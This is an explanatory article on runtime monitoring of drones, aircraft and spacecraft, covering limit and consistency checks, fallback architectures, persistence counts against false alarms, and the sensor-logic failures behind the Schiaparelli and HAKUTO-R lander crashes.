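# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems: checking variables, requirements and the results of actions

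## What a runtime monitor is and the three things it can check

A runtime monitor is a small program or device that observes a system while it operates and checks whether a stated condition holds. Engineers fit monitors to spacecraft, drones, robots and cars, and more recently to software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. A monitor can be a single line of code that compares a temperature with a limit, or it can track a rule about the order of events over a whole flight. Computer scientists call this subject runtime verification. Aviation engineers, who mainly want to keep the aircraft safe once something has gone wrong, tend to use the term run-time assurance.

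A monitor receives a time-ordered record of values and events, called a trace. From the trace it computes a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet decidable, sometimes with a number for the margin. The response to a violation may be a log entry, an alarm, a blocked command or a switch to a fallback, which is a simpler and better-verified behaviour that replaces the main one.

### Why testing and proof leave a gap

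Before deployment, engineers have long relied on testing and, where practical, on mathematical proof. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, places monitoring between the two. Testing runs the system through scenarios chosen in advance. It takes little effort, but nobody can choose every situation that a delivery drone will meet. Formal verification takes a model M of the system and a property φ and proves that every run σ of M satisfies φ. This result is much stronger, but it takes a great deal of work and scales badly once the model has to include the continuous physics of a moving vehicle. The proof also holds only for the model, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls the distance between design-time models and the world at runtime the "reality gap".

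A monitor tests whether the single trace that the machine is producing now satisfies φ, rather than whether every run does. This is a far easier question, and *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) notes that answering it doesn't require a model of the system. However, the answer covers only the current run. Even if today's flight satisfies φ, tomorrow's may violate it, and the monitor may detect the violation only as it happens.

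Learned components widen the gap because a neural network that picks a drone's landing spot from camera images contains no written rule for an engineer to review. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) state in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that traditional approaches cannot assure systems built with machine learning or off-the-shelf parts. A monitor can still compare the network's output, or the drone's resulting behaviour, with a stated condition.

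The gap existed before machine learning, though. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) argues that certified aircraft software nearly always does what its requirements say, and that failures come mostly from assumptions that don't hold. One example is a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. The unit that supplied the autopilot with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart algorithm assumed at most one faulty accelerometer, so the autopilot received essentially random inputs and made the aircraft deviate wildly from its flight path several times. Rushby doubts that anyone could have built a monitor to check that assumption, because a component often fails in ways that the rest of the system cannot detect.

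### From signal to response

A monitor first needs access to the system's signals. Engineers can add wires that mirror a sensor's output, add code that publishes values, or let the monitor listen on a bus, the shared line over which components already exchange messages. Schirmer prefers the bus when it carries the necessary signals, because listening changes nothing in the system itself. The monitor cannot report a violation that leaves no trace in the signals it reads. For learned components, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) favours states with a clear meaning over the opaque activations inside a network. The monitor can then be no more reliable than the step that converts physical and neural states into those readable values.

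Next the monitor evaluates its condition, usually at every new sample, and issues a verdict. Bollig uses three values, which are true, false and a question mark for "undecided". The third is necessary because the monitor has seen only the beginning of a run. For example, the rule that a drone must never leave its permitted area is violated by a single position outside it, but remains undecided as long as the drone stays inside and the flight continues. The rule that the drone must eventually land is undecided until touchdown satisfies it, because a drone still in the air might land later. A rule with a deadline, such as "land within ten minutes", has a definite answer after ten minutes at the latest, which is why practical monitors use many time limits. Some monitors also compute a margin, for example that the drone is 12 m inside the boundary, and a shrinking margin gives warning before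 any violation.

When a check fails, the simplest response is to log the failure or alert a person. The strongest is enforcement, where the monitor's verdict prevents the system from carrying out the offending behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned control, warns that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous, for example when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. The survey recommends that designers specify, for each monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and the deadline for that response. The deadline matters because a correct verdict is of little use once no safe manoeuvre remains.

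Responding to a false alarm, in which a monitor reports a violation although the system is behaving acceptably, can do more damage than having no monitor. Rushby describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. A check in the display system treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and responded by resetting a data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a major upset.

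The monitoring described so far is online, meaning it runs during operation. An online monitor has to process events in the order they arrive, within fixed limits on memory and time, and without access to later events. Offline monitoring examines a log after the run has finished, so it cannot prevent a failure during that run. But it can go through the log many times, forwards and backwards, with as much computing power as the engineers choose to use, which makes it suitable for debugging and for gathering evidence for certification.

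Designers also have to decide where an online monitor runs. A monitor on the same computer as the system has direct access to internal data such as processor load, shares a clock with everything it observes and can react quickly, but it may fail too if that computer crashes. Using a separate computer keeps a failure of one from spreading to the other, but the monitor can then observe less of the system, and the clocks have to be synchronised. The extra computer also adds weight and draws power, which matters on small aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a monitor on separate hardware, but only for drones with a take-off mass above 10 kg, because of the overhead of isolation and redundancy.

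### Three checks on one drone

Suppose a drone carries an altimeter, a satellite positioning receiver and an autopilot that accepts commands such as "climb".

A variable check tests one value against fixed limits, an expected value or a maximum rate of change. For this drone, it might require the altitude reading to lie between 0 and 120 m. A reading of 4,000 m fails and almost certainly means a broken sensor or a corrupted message. A reading of 130 m also fails, but the check alone cannot distinguish a bad altimeter from a drone that has climbed too high. A consistency check, which is a variable check that compares two sources for the same quantity, would help by comparing the altimeter reading with the height from the positioning receiver.

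A requirement monitor checks whether the system meets a stated requirement, usually one that relates several variables over time. Here, the requirement is that the drone stays inside its permitted area. Latitude and longitude can each be plausible even when the position they give is outside that area. If a gust carries the drone across the boundary at a height of 60 m, the altitude check passes and only the requirement monitor reports a violation.

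A post-condition check runs after a command and tests whether the system has reached the state that the command was meant to bring about. After a "climb" command, for example, the altimeter might have to show a rise within three seconds. If the altimeter freezes at 50 m, the range check keeps passing because 50 m is within the allowed range, and the area rule is unaffected. The post-condition check fails at the next climb command because the reading does not rise. This failure does not show whether the altimeter or the motors are dead, since both faults produce the same result.

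These categories overlap, and a post-condition in particular can be written as a requirement. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (2023), give a flight rule for NASA's SwiftUAS, an experimental electric aircraft: after a take-off command it must reach 600 ft within 40 seconds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, the rule reads

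□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40] (alt ≥ 600)).

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 40 seconds". Logically, the take-off post-condition is a requirement like any other, and so is the altitude range, which requires the reading to lie between 0 and 120 at every moment. The post-condition differs because it is tied to a command. The area rule applies at every sample, but the take-off rule applies only once someone orders a take-off, so a flight without that order satisfies it trivially.

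A check on the result of a command works only if the monitor sees the command, as an incident in Rushby's paper shows. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks, with the healthier one in charge, and both had known faults. The one in charge computed correct pump commands but could not put them on the data bus, so they never reached the pumps. A post-condition check inside that computer, comparing each command with the later fuel levels, could have exposed the failure. The same check on the bus would have missed the failure because no command appeared there to trigger it. Rushby suggests a requirement that the pumps activate at least once per hour, which sets a deadline and does not depend on a command.

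### Five levels at which a check can apply

Checks also differ in how much of the system they cover. Aviation standards divide an aircraft into items (single units of hardware or software), systems (items that work together on one function) and the aircraft as a whole. Schirmer and colleagues added the mission and the operation above these levels, reasoning that an autonomous aircraft's safety depends heavily on where it flies and for what purpose. The examples below come from Schirmer and colleagues or from Schirmer alone, and the last column shows where the three checks fit.

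| Level | What a check at this level covers | Example | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element, such as a sensor | The average altitude over one second varies by at most 5 m each second | Variable check (rate of change) |
| System | A combination of related items | Acceleration summed over one second matches the change in velocity | Variable check (consistency) |
| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altitude rises within three seconds | Post-condition check |
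| Mission | The objective of this flight | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | Requirement monitor |
| Operation | The rules that every mission must obey | The aircraft stays inside a geofence, a virtual boundary | Requirement monitor |

The levels and checks match only loosely. A designer could attach a post-condition to the command "Fly to waypoint A" at the mission level. One of Schirmer's operation-level rules requires the aircraft to trigger a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace. This rule resembles a post-condition but starts from an outside event. Still, the pattern is natural because checking whether values are believable mostly involves single sensors or small groups of them, while checking whether behaviour is permitted usually requires data from the whole vehicle.

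### The run-time assurance architecture of ASTM F3269-21

A monitor's verdict protects people only if something acts on it. For aircraft, the usual reference design comes from standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM International. In *ASTM F3269* (2021), Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, highly reliable controller can take over from a high-performance one.

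The standard uses the term "complex function" for any part that has not gone through accepted aviation design practice, such as a neural network or a commercial autopilot whose source code nobody can inspect. The complex function normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor evaluates its output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is heading out of its safe state, it commands a switch to hand control to a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. This function might release a parachute or return the aircraft to level flight. The switch passes on commands from only one source at a time.

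An input manager filters data before the monitor and the recovery function use it. It discards values outside their possible range, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other. Both are variable checks, used here to keep bad data from corrupting a requirement monitor.

The standard distinguishes two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, is the limit of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The trigger threshold, where the monitor starts the switch, lies far enough inside the outer limit to leave time for detection, switching and recovery. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s straight towards its geofence, needs one second to detect the danger and switch, and can then brake at 3 m/s². It covers 15 m before braking starts and 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m while it brakes, so the threshold must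 be at least 52.5 m inside the fence, before any allowance for wind or position error. A wider margin is safer but reduces the usable airspace and produces more false alarms. ASTM therefore asks designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", which is rapid switching back and forth near the threshold. The monitor may return control to the complex function once the aircraft is back inside the threshold.

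Protection also requires a monitor and a fallback that both work in the situation at hand. The standard defines coverage as the set of operating points where at least one monitor can detect the misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

where each D_RF is the region in which one recovery function works and each D_M the region in which one monitor does. A parachute that needs 30 m of height to open adds no coverage at 10 m, however good the monitor is. Designers must add a monitor or a fallback for such points, or keep the aircraft away from them.

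The complex function does not have to be software. In ASTM's worked example, automatic ground collision avoidance, it is the pilot. The pilot flies until impact with the ground is imminent, then an autopilot performs the recovery, and the pilot gets the controls back when the flight path is clear of terrain. The US Air Force has fielded automatic ground collision avoidance on its F-16 fighters.

This arrangement depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback being more trustworthy than the part they guard. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) identifies where this fails. A geofence requires only a geometric check, which engineers can verify thoroughly. Other decisions require judgement under uncertainty, such as whether a landing spot seen only by camera is free of people. The monitor may then need a learned component of its own, which would make it at least as hard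 to assure as the complex function it guards.

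## Limit checks on spacecraft: NASA's Limit Checker and the European monitoring service

Engineers use variable checks most routinely on spacecraft. A spacecraft sends its measurements to Earth as telemetry. Operators can see this telemetry only while an antenna is in contact, so checks run both on the ground and on board. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes both for the Carruthers observatory. Ground software compares the telemetry with limits and notifies on-call operators of any violation. If an onboard check finds a value beyond a critical limit, the spacecraft points at the Sun and rolls slowly. If that is not enough, it powers down its instruments and enters safe mode, a minimal configuration in which it can survive until operators intervene.

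This design has a long history. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) reports that the Pluto probe launched with 126 rules for checking its own health. The rules triggered stored sets of commands, which could switch units on or off, change the spacecraft's mode, or enable or disable other rules.

### Watchpoints and actionpoints in NASA's core Flight System

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed the core Flight System, a set of flight programs that missions can reuse. One of these programs, the Limit Checker, compares telemetry values with predefined thresholds. According to NASA, it issues an event message when a threshold condition occurs and may also start a relative time sequence, a stored list of commands.

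Engineers configure the Limit Checker by filling in two tables. The first table holds watchpoints, which each compare one telemetry value with one threshold. The second holds actionpoints. Each actionpoint combines watchpoints using AND, OR and NOT, and specifies the command sequence to start. The program updates a watchpoint whenever a packet containing its value arrives, and evaluates the actionpoints once per second.

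NOS3, a NASA simulator for small satellites, includes an example mission whose tables appear in NOS3's *STF*. Watchpoint 27 is true when the battery voltage falls below 24,240 mV, which the table treats as 60% charge. The matching actionpoint starts a sequence that pauses science, cuts power to the instrument and activates a second actionpoint. The second actionpoint resumes science once the voltage exceeds 24,960 mV, or 90%. The 720 mV gap between the thresholds prevents chattering. With a single threshold, the voltage might rise slightly when the instrument turned off, which would switch the instrument back on and pull the voltage down again.

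Actionpoints can also relate several variables. To detect when the satellite is over the continental United States, the example mission combines five watchpoints: two for latitude, two for longitude and one for whether operators have enabled science there. It uses the negation of the same five to detect that the satellite has left the region and should switch the instrument off. This is a simple requirement monitor, although it checks only the latest values. The logic has no operator for time, so it cannot by itself express a rule such as "reach 600 ft within 40 seconds".

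### An instrument fault in the NOS3 simulator

NOS3's *Scenario* for a device fault shows how the pieces work together. A satellite's science instrument passed every test on the ground but locks up intermittently in orbit. The mission's scientists find that the fault has occurred when the spacecraft is in science mode and the instrument's status value is not zero. They decide the safest response is to restart the spacecraft into safe mode.

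A watchpoint for science mode already exists, so the engineers add only watchpoint 24, which is true when the instrument status is not zero. When both watchpoints are true, actionpoint 36 starts command sequence 36, which disables the instrument's software, turns off its power switch and restarts the flight software. To test this, the user sends a command directly to the simulated instrument to set its status to 1. Actionpoint 36 then fires and the satellite restarts.

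A watchpoint locates the value it tests by its byte offset from the start of a telemetry packet. The instrument status begins at bit 232, so the engineer must enter an offset of 29 bytes (232/8). If the offset were wrong, the watchpoint would test an unrelated value without any warning, and it might never fire or might restart a healthy spacecraft.

If the instrument is still broken after the restart and the actionpoint is still active, the spacecraft could restart again and again. NOS3 therefore leaves actionpoint 36 off when the spacecraft boots into safe mode. The command sequence for entering science mode turns it on, and the sequence for leaving science mode turns it off. The same check would still restart the spacecraft if operators returned to science mode with the fault present.

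### The European monitoring service, ST[12]

European missions have a common standard for the same job, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016). Its publisher, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. The standard defines numbered services through which the ground controls a spacecraft. Service 1 reports whether commands were accepted and carried out, and service 12, written ST[12], is on-board monitoring. A revision was open for public review from December 2024 to February 2025 (ECSS, 2024).

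ST[12] has three types of check, the last of them optional.

| Check | Passes when | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check | Low limit ≤ value ≤ high limit | Measured quantities, such as a temperature |
| Expected-value check | Selected bits of the value equal an expected value | Status values, such as a switch being on |
| Delta check | Low threshold ≤ change between consecutive values ≤ high threshold | Measured quantities that should change at a limited rate |

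A delta check can average several consecutive changes before comparing them with its thresholds, which reduces the effect of noise. A frozen sensor passes the check unless the thresholds exclude a change of zero. A failed delta check doesn't prove a sensor fault, because the measured quantity may have jumped. Software that rejected a real jump in measured altitude contributed to the loss of the lunar lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1 in 2023.

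Each check also has a monitoring interval, the time between two evaluations, and a repetition number, which is the standard's name for a persistence count. It can have a validity condition too, a test on another value that must pass before the check runs. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) gives the example of a gyroscope, whose output is random while its power is off, so a limit check on that output makes sense only when the power is on.

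At the end of each interval, the service works through the following steps:

1. It evaluates the validity condition. If the condition is false, it marks the check "invalid", sets the repetition counter back to zero and stops there.
2. Otherwise it takes a new sample and performs the check.
3. If the required number of consecutive checks have given the same result, that result becomes the established status, for example "within limits" or "above high limit".
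4. If this status differs from the previous one, the service records the change and, if the designers have attached an event to it, raises that event.

The results in step 3 must agree exactly, so two readings above the high limit followed by one below the low limit do not count as three failures. Until enough results agree, a newly enabled check has the status "unchecked", which corresponds to the undecided verdict described earlier. The report of a change gives the time of the first sample that contributed to it, so operators learn when the problem began as well as when the count was complete.

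An event can go to the ground and can also trigger a command through a separate event-action service. Designers can group checks, as with NASA's actionpoints. A group raises its own event when at least a set number of its checks fail at the same time. Setting that number to one combines the checks with OR, and setting it to the size of the group combines them with AND.

### Herschel's monitoring table

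The European Space Agency's Herschel infrared observatory, launched in 2009, had such a service. It predates the 2016 standard, but its monitoring commands carry the same service number. *Monitoring table maintenance* (Manganelli, 2010) explains each field of a table entry. The monitoring interval is set in units of 1/8 second, and operators can choose 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2 second, or any whole number of seconds.

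Each entry compares a value with a single number, using one of six comparisons such as "larger than" or "not equal to". The comparison describes the abnormal condition, so it is false when the reading is healthy. To require a temperature of at most 40 °C, an operator enters "larger than 40". A range with both an upper and a lower limit needs two entries. NASA's watchpoint for a low battery also describes the abnormal condition, while the limit check in the 2016 standard describes the acceptable range. An operator used to one convention could easily enter a check backwards in the other, and Manganelli's procedure repeats the warning that the stored number is the out-of-range value.

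Every entry has two events. The first reports that a parameter has gone out of range and can start an action on board. The second reports the return to normal and is for information only, according to Manganelli (2010) in *Enable or disable the on board monitoring for a parameter*. Disabling a check counts as a critical operation, so operators must send a separate arming command first, and the procedure strongly recommends against disabling the whole service. When operators edit a live entry, the new threshold might already be violated. Manganelli (2010) says in *Default MOT uplink (editable)* that they may have to disable the entry before changing it, to avoid an immediate reaction.

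### How many bad readings should raise an alarm

The repetition number matters because sensors and data links produce occasional bad readings. Suppose a monitor samples a temperature once a second and 1% of the readings wrongly cross a limit. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, a monitor that responds to every bad reading would raise 864 false alarms. Operators would soon ignore the alarms, and they could not safely let the monitor restart a spacecraft.

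Now suppose the monitor requires three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive readings are all bad is 0.01³, or one in a million. That gives 86,400 × 0.000001 = 0.0864 false alarms a day, or about one every 12 days. Requiring a fourth bad reading would reduce this to about one every three years.

Each extra reading delays detection of a real fault. A fault begins at some moment between two samples, so the first bad reading comes up to one second later and the third comes two seconds after that. The monitor therefore detects the fault after 2 to 3 seconds, instead of within one. More generally, with a sampling interval of T seconds, a chance p of a bad reading and a persistence count of n,

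false alarms per day ≈ (86,400/T) × pⁿ, and detection takes between (n − 1)T and nT seconds.

A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a battery that warms up over an hour, but it could matter a great deal for a thruster stuck open. The count can also miss intermittent violations. A loose connection that keeps giving two bad readings and then a good one never reaches three bad readings in a row.

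According to the formula, sampling faster would avoid the trade-off if the errors were independent. At eight samples a second, a count of four would give one false alarm in about 145 days and detect a fault within half a second. But readings taken an eighth of a second apart are much more likely to share the same disturbance, so their errors may not be independent.

Herschel had an extreme case of this. Some of its table entries monitored the results of other checks, which the software updated only once a second, and Manganelli calls intervals shorter than a second "not sensible" for those entries. If the software sampled such a result eight times a second, it would read one bad result about eight times in a row, enough to satisfy a count of three. NASA's Limit Checker can have the same problem. If a packet arrives every five seconds and the program evaluates actionpoints every second, about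 five consecutive evaluations use the same reading.

The calculation no longer holds if errors come in bursts. Suppose 1% of the readings are still bad at one sample a second, but each bad reading now has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 864 bad readings a day then form about 432 bursts, averaging two readings each. A quarter of the bursts (0.5 × 0.5) last for at least three readings, so the monitor produces 108 false alarms a day instead of one in 12 days. To get back to roughly the earlier rate, the designer would need a count of 13 or 14, and detection would take up to 14 seconds. If the sensor sticks at a bad value, no count will prevent a false alarm.

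A designer therefore needs to know how often bad readings occur and how long they typically last. The designer can get both figures from recorded telemetry, but only for disturbances that have already happened.

### Setting limits and changing them with the operating mode

A monitored value usually has two sets of limits. Ball Aerospace (2018), in its documentation for COSMOS, a program for commanding spacecraft and displaying their telemetry, explains that red limits traditionally mark the values at which damage may occur. Yellow limits lie a certain percentage inside the red ones, so that an operator has a chance to respond before the value reaches red. ST[12] allows the same arrangement on board, with one check for warning limits and another for danger limits on the same value.

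Limits change over a long mission. A file from the Chandra X-ray Center's *MSID Limits* records more than two decades of changes to the ground limits for a camera on the Chandra space telescope. In 2006 the upper yellow limit for one panel of the camera's electronics was 30 °C. Operators raised it to 35 °C in 2011, 37.5 °C in 2014 and 38.5 °C in 2018, and it is now 40.5 °C, two degrees below the red limit. Each increase removed alarms at temperatures that the team had come to accept, but the latest value leaves little warning before the red limit is reached. When another temperature sensor failed, the team set its limits to about ±1,000 degrees, so no reading can trigger an alarm and the temperature at that point no longer has a working check.

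A change of operating mode can also make a normal value look like a fault. The Chandra file has two sets of limits for one heater's voltage, 25 to 34 V when the heater is on and at most 1 V when it is off. With the wrong set, the check raises an alarm for a healthy heater. A single range wide enough for both modes would miss the failure the check is meant to detect, because it would accept 0 V from a heater that should be on.

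Chandra's operators did widen one range in August 2018. They lowered the yellow limit for a current from 0.60 to 0.35 amperes, to stop alerts whenever they powered down some of the camera's processors between observations. Since then, a drop to 0.4 amperes during an observation, when the processors should be running, has raised no yellow alarm. Separate limits for the two states would have kept that alarm, but the monitor would have had to track which state the camera was in.

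Herschel handled this by linking table entries to the state of a unit. When a command switched a unit on or off, the software first disabled the entries for the old state, then enabled those for the new state at the end of the command sequence. Neither set was checked during the switch, when voltages and currents pass through values that would be abnormal in either state. Special activities could also have their own entries, and *Decontamination MOT and EAT entries definition* (Picallo, 2010) lists a group of them for decontamination. The software on New Horizons could instead calculate a limit in flight.

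Mode-dependent limits add a new way to fail because the monitor depends on a correct report of the mode. If a switch's status reads "off" while its unit is still running, the monitor applies the wrong limits or skips the check. An expected-value check, which compares the reported state with the commanded one, detects a switch that did not change as commanded, but not one whose position is misreported.

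### What the October 2025 operability standard requires

The revised operability standard turns much of this experience into requirements for unmanned European spacecraft. Its monitoring rules fall under failure detection, isolation and recovery, the functions that find a fault, contain it and restore service.

The standard forbids these functions to act on a single sample of a value. Designers can use consecutive samples or redundant readings instead. If a sensor is stuck, more consecutive samples from it do not help, but readings from a second sensor do, provided that the two sensors do not share the cause of the fault. Automatic functions may use only valid data, which excludes old values from equipment that has since been switched off. Limits must leave enough margin around the normal operating range to avoid false alarms without compromising the mission's safety. ECSS gives no number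 for that margin, so each mission has to choose its own.

Operators must be able to change thresholds and repetition counts by command, monitor any on-board value on request, and switch each automatic function on or off. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they re-enable it. A team can therefore correct a badly chosen limit after launch, but it can also introduce an error, so the standard requires protection against unintended changes, for example by making operators unlock a setting before they modify it.

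The standard requires fault detection to be independent of the functions that normally control the spacecraft. An attitude monitor might use different sensors from those used to steer the spacecraft, so that one faulty sensor cannot affect both. The standard also requires that a single failure trigger only one check. Otherwise, one failed power supply could set off alarms in every unit it feeds, and several automatic responses might then interfere with each other.

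Other requirements address the kind of loops described in the NOS3 scenario. The spacecraft must not switch endlessly between a main unit and its backup, and a local recovery must not switch to a unit already suspected of failure. Recovery from safe mode is controlled from the ground, so a person can examine the fault before the spacecraft resumes the activity that exposed it.

The standard would also discourage the response chosen in that scenario, because it requires spacecraft to handle a failure at the lowest possible level and to enter safe mode only when the failure affects a critical function of the whole system. For a locked-up instrument, a European design would normally start by resetting or switching off the instrument and leave the rest of the spacecraft running.

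## Two lost landers: Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R Mission 1

An orbiting spacecraft that fails a limit check can usually enter safe mode and wait for its operators. But a lander in the last minutes of its descent keeps losing height or burning fuel, so its software has to act on some altitude value, even a doubtful one. Europe's Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016, and HAKUTO-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023. Both crashed because their software used a wrong altitude, even though an onboard instrument was measuring the distance to the ground correctly.

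### How Schiaparelli computed a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) wanted to use Schiaparelli, a 577 kg test vehicle, to demonstrate a Mars landing before sending a rover. *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) describes a design with almost no redundancy. The vehicle had one inertial measurement unit, which measured rotation and acceleration, and one radar, which measured the distance to the ground after the front heat shield had fallen away.

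The software calculated the lander's attitude (its orientation) during the descent because no instrument measured it directly. It started from a reading of the Sun's direction before entry. For every sample, it then multiplied the rotation rate by the time step and added the result to the previous angle. An error in the rate therefore stayed in the angle.

ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the report of the inquiry into the loss, reconstructs the descent. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. Its rotation rate exceeded the maximum that the motion sensor could measure, so the sensor flagged its output as saturated. While the flag was set, the software integrated the maximum rate, as though the lander were turning steadily in one direction. The lander was actually swinging back and forth, so most of its rotation cancelled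 out. The saturation lasted about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), and left the attitude estimate wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down.

The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute's release. It measured the range r along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude h using the estimated angle θ between that axis and the vertical:

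h = r × cos θ

By then the swinging had died down to less than 3°. The cosine of 3° is 0.999, so the altitude should have been almost equal to the range. The range of 3.7 km and the formula were correct, but the angle of 165° was wrong. Its cosine is −0.966, so the formula gives 3.7 × (−0.966) ≈ −3.6 km, which is far below the surface of Mars. No check tested whether this altitude was plausible.

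The software did have a consistency check, which compared changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the motion sensor. This check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only one cause of failure, a fault in the radar, and had reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar. The software therefore used the radar data after the time limit and combined them with the wrong attitude. The check could detect the problem but could not change the outcome, because a failure only delayed the use of the radar data by a few seconds.

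The rest of the descent followed from tests that worked as written.

| Time (UTC) | Test | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Has deceleration reached the level for the parachute? | Yes, correctly | Release the parachute |
| Up to 14:46:46 | Do the radar and the motion sensor agree? | No, for over 5 seconds | Use the radar data anyway |
| By 14:46:49 | Is the altitude below the limit for dropping the parachute? | Yes, wrongly | Drop the parachute and back shell |
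| 14:46:54 | Is the lander's energy below the limit for stopping the thrusters? | Yes, wrongly | Stop the thrusters |

The last test added the lander's kinetic energy to its potential energy, which is proportional to altitude. At an altitude of −3.6 km, the sum is negative unless the lander is moving faster than about 160 m/s. The software therefore stopped the thrusters as soon as their control logic allowed, after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground 34 seconds later at about 150 m/s.

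The altitude and energy tests each had an upper limit but no lower one. This is sensible if the input can be trusted, since a lander that is lower than expected still needs to release its parachute. But it also means that a negative altitude, which is impossible, passes more easily than a positive one that is inaccurate.

### The inquiry's causes and recommendations

One of the four root causes the inquiry identified was the parachute model, which did not include how a canopy's area oscillates when it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran simulations with a more detailed model, the motion sensor saturated in many cases. The project's own simulations had already shown rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, and the inquiry judged the margin above that figure inadequate.

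The other causes were the long saturation flag and the software's handling of it, weak analysis of possible failures, and poor control of subcontractors and delivered hardware. The team believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when accepting the sensor or tested the sensor's behaviour in saturation afterwards. At 165 degrees per second, a 15-millisecond flag would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees, which changes the computed altitude by only 0.1%. The inquiry agrees that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag. The missing altitude check would then probably have gone unnoticed.

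Money and schedule also contributed. The project gave up redundant electronics during development for lack of funds, and pressure to meet the 2016 launch window encouraged shortcuts in fault handling. The inquiry did not accept the lack of redundancy as an excuse for simple checks, because the lander already carried partly redundant data. It recommended five checks for future landers, which the table compares with the events of the descent. The acceleration and timeline entries are calculated here from the inquiry's figures.

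| Recommended check | What it could have found |
|---|---|
| Is the attitude plausible? | The radar was receiving echoes from the ground while the estimate had it facing the sky |
| Is the altitude positive? | An altitude of about −3.6 km |
| Is the change in altitude possible? | A change from 3.7 km to a negative value within one second |
| Is the downward acceleration no greater than gravity? | An apparent acceleration of nearly twice gravity |
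| Does the descent match the planned timeline? | Thrusters starting about 44 seconds early |

The acceleration check could have exposed the error without the radar. During a steady descent, drag from the parachute balances gravity, so the motion sensor registers an upward push of about one Martian gravity. With its attitude estimate nearly inverted, the software would have interpreted this push as downward and added it to gravity. The inquiry proposed the check only for the final descent. If designers had also run it under the parachute, it could have detected the error as soon as the swinging died down, well before the radar came on.

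The failed consistency check had already shown that detection alone would not have saved the lander, so the inquiry also asked for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded data.

### How HAKUTO-R Mission 1 rejected a correct altitude

HAKUTO-R Mission 1 estimated its altitude from motion sensors and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the descent began about 100 km above the Moon at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. SpaceNews reported that the estimate and the laser readings had converged before the lander reached Atlas, the crater where it was due to land.

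As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km and the laser rangefinder's reading rose sharply. The reading now differed from the software's altitude estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so a filter treated it as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data for the rest of the descent. ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed.

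The altitude estimate now depended on the motion sensors alone. When it reached zero, the lander was upright and descending at no more than about 1 m/s, as intended for the last moments before touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. At 1 m/s, the remaining descent would have taken about 83 minutes, longer than the 63 minutes planned for the whole descent. The lander continued to descend slowly on its thrusters until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

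The height of the rim explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error. Drift in the motion-based estimate may explain the rest, since small errors in measured acceleration accumulate when no other sensor corrects them. In its account, ispace does not say how much each contributed.

The filter's limit was based on the assumption that the ground was fairly flat. The mission was originally going to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden change of 3 km would almost certainly mean a broken sensor. ispace moved the landing to Atlas after the critical design review, which ended in February 2021. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the company wanted to maximise the mission's benefit to itself and its payload customers. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that ispace chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022.

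ispace had simulated many landings, but the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. A filter that was reasonable for the old site became dangerous at the new one without anyone changing a line of code. The American engineering company Draper had written the landing software, and ispace accepted responsibility because it had set the requirements.

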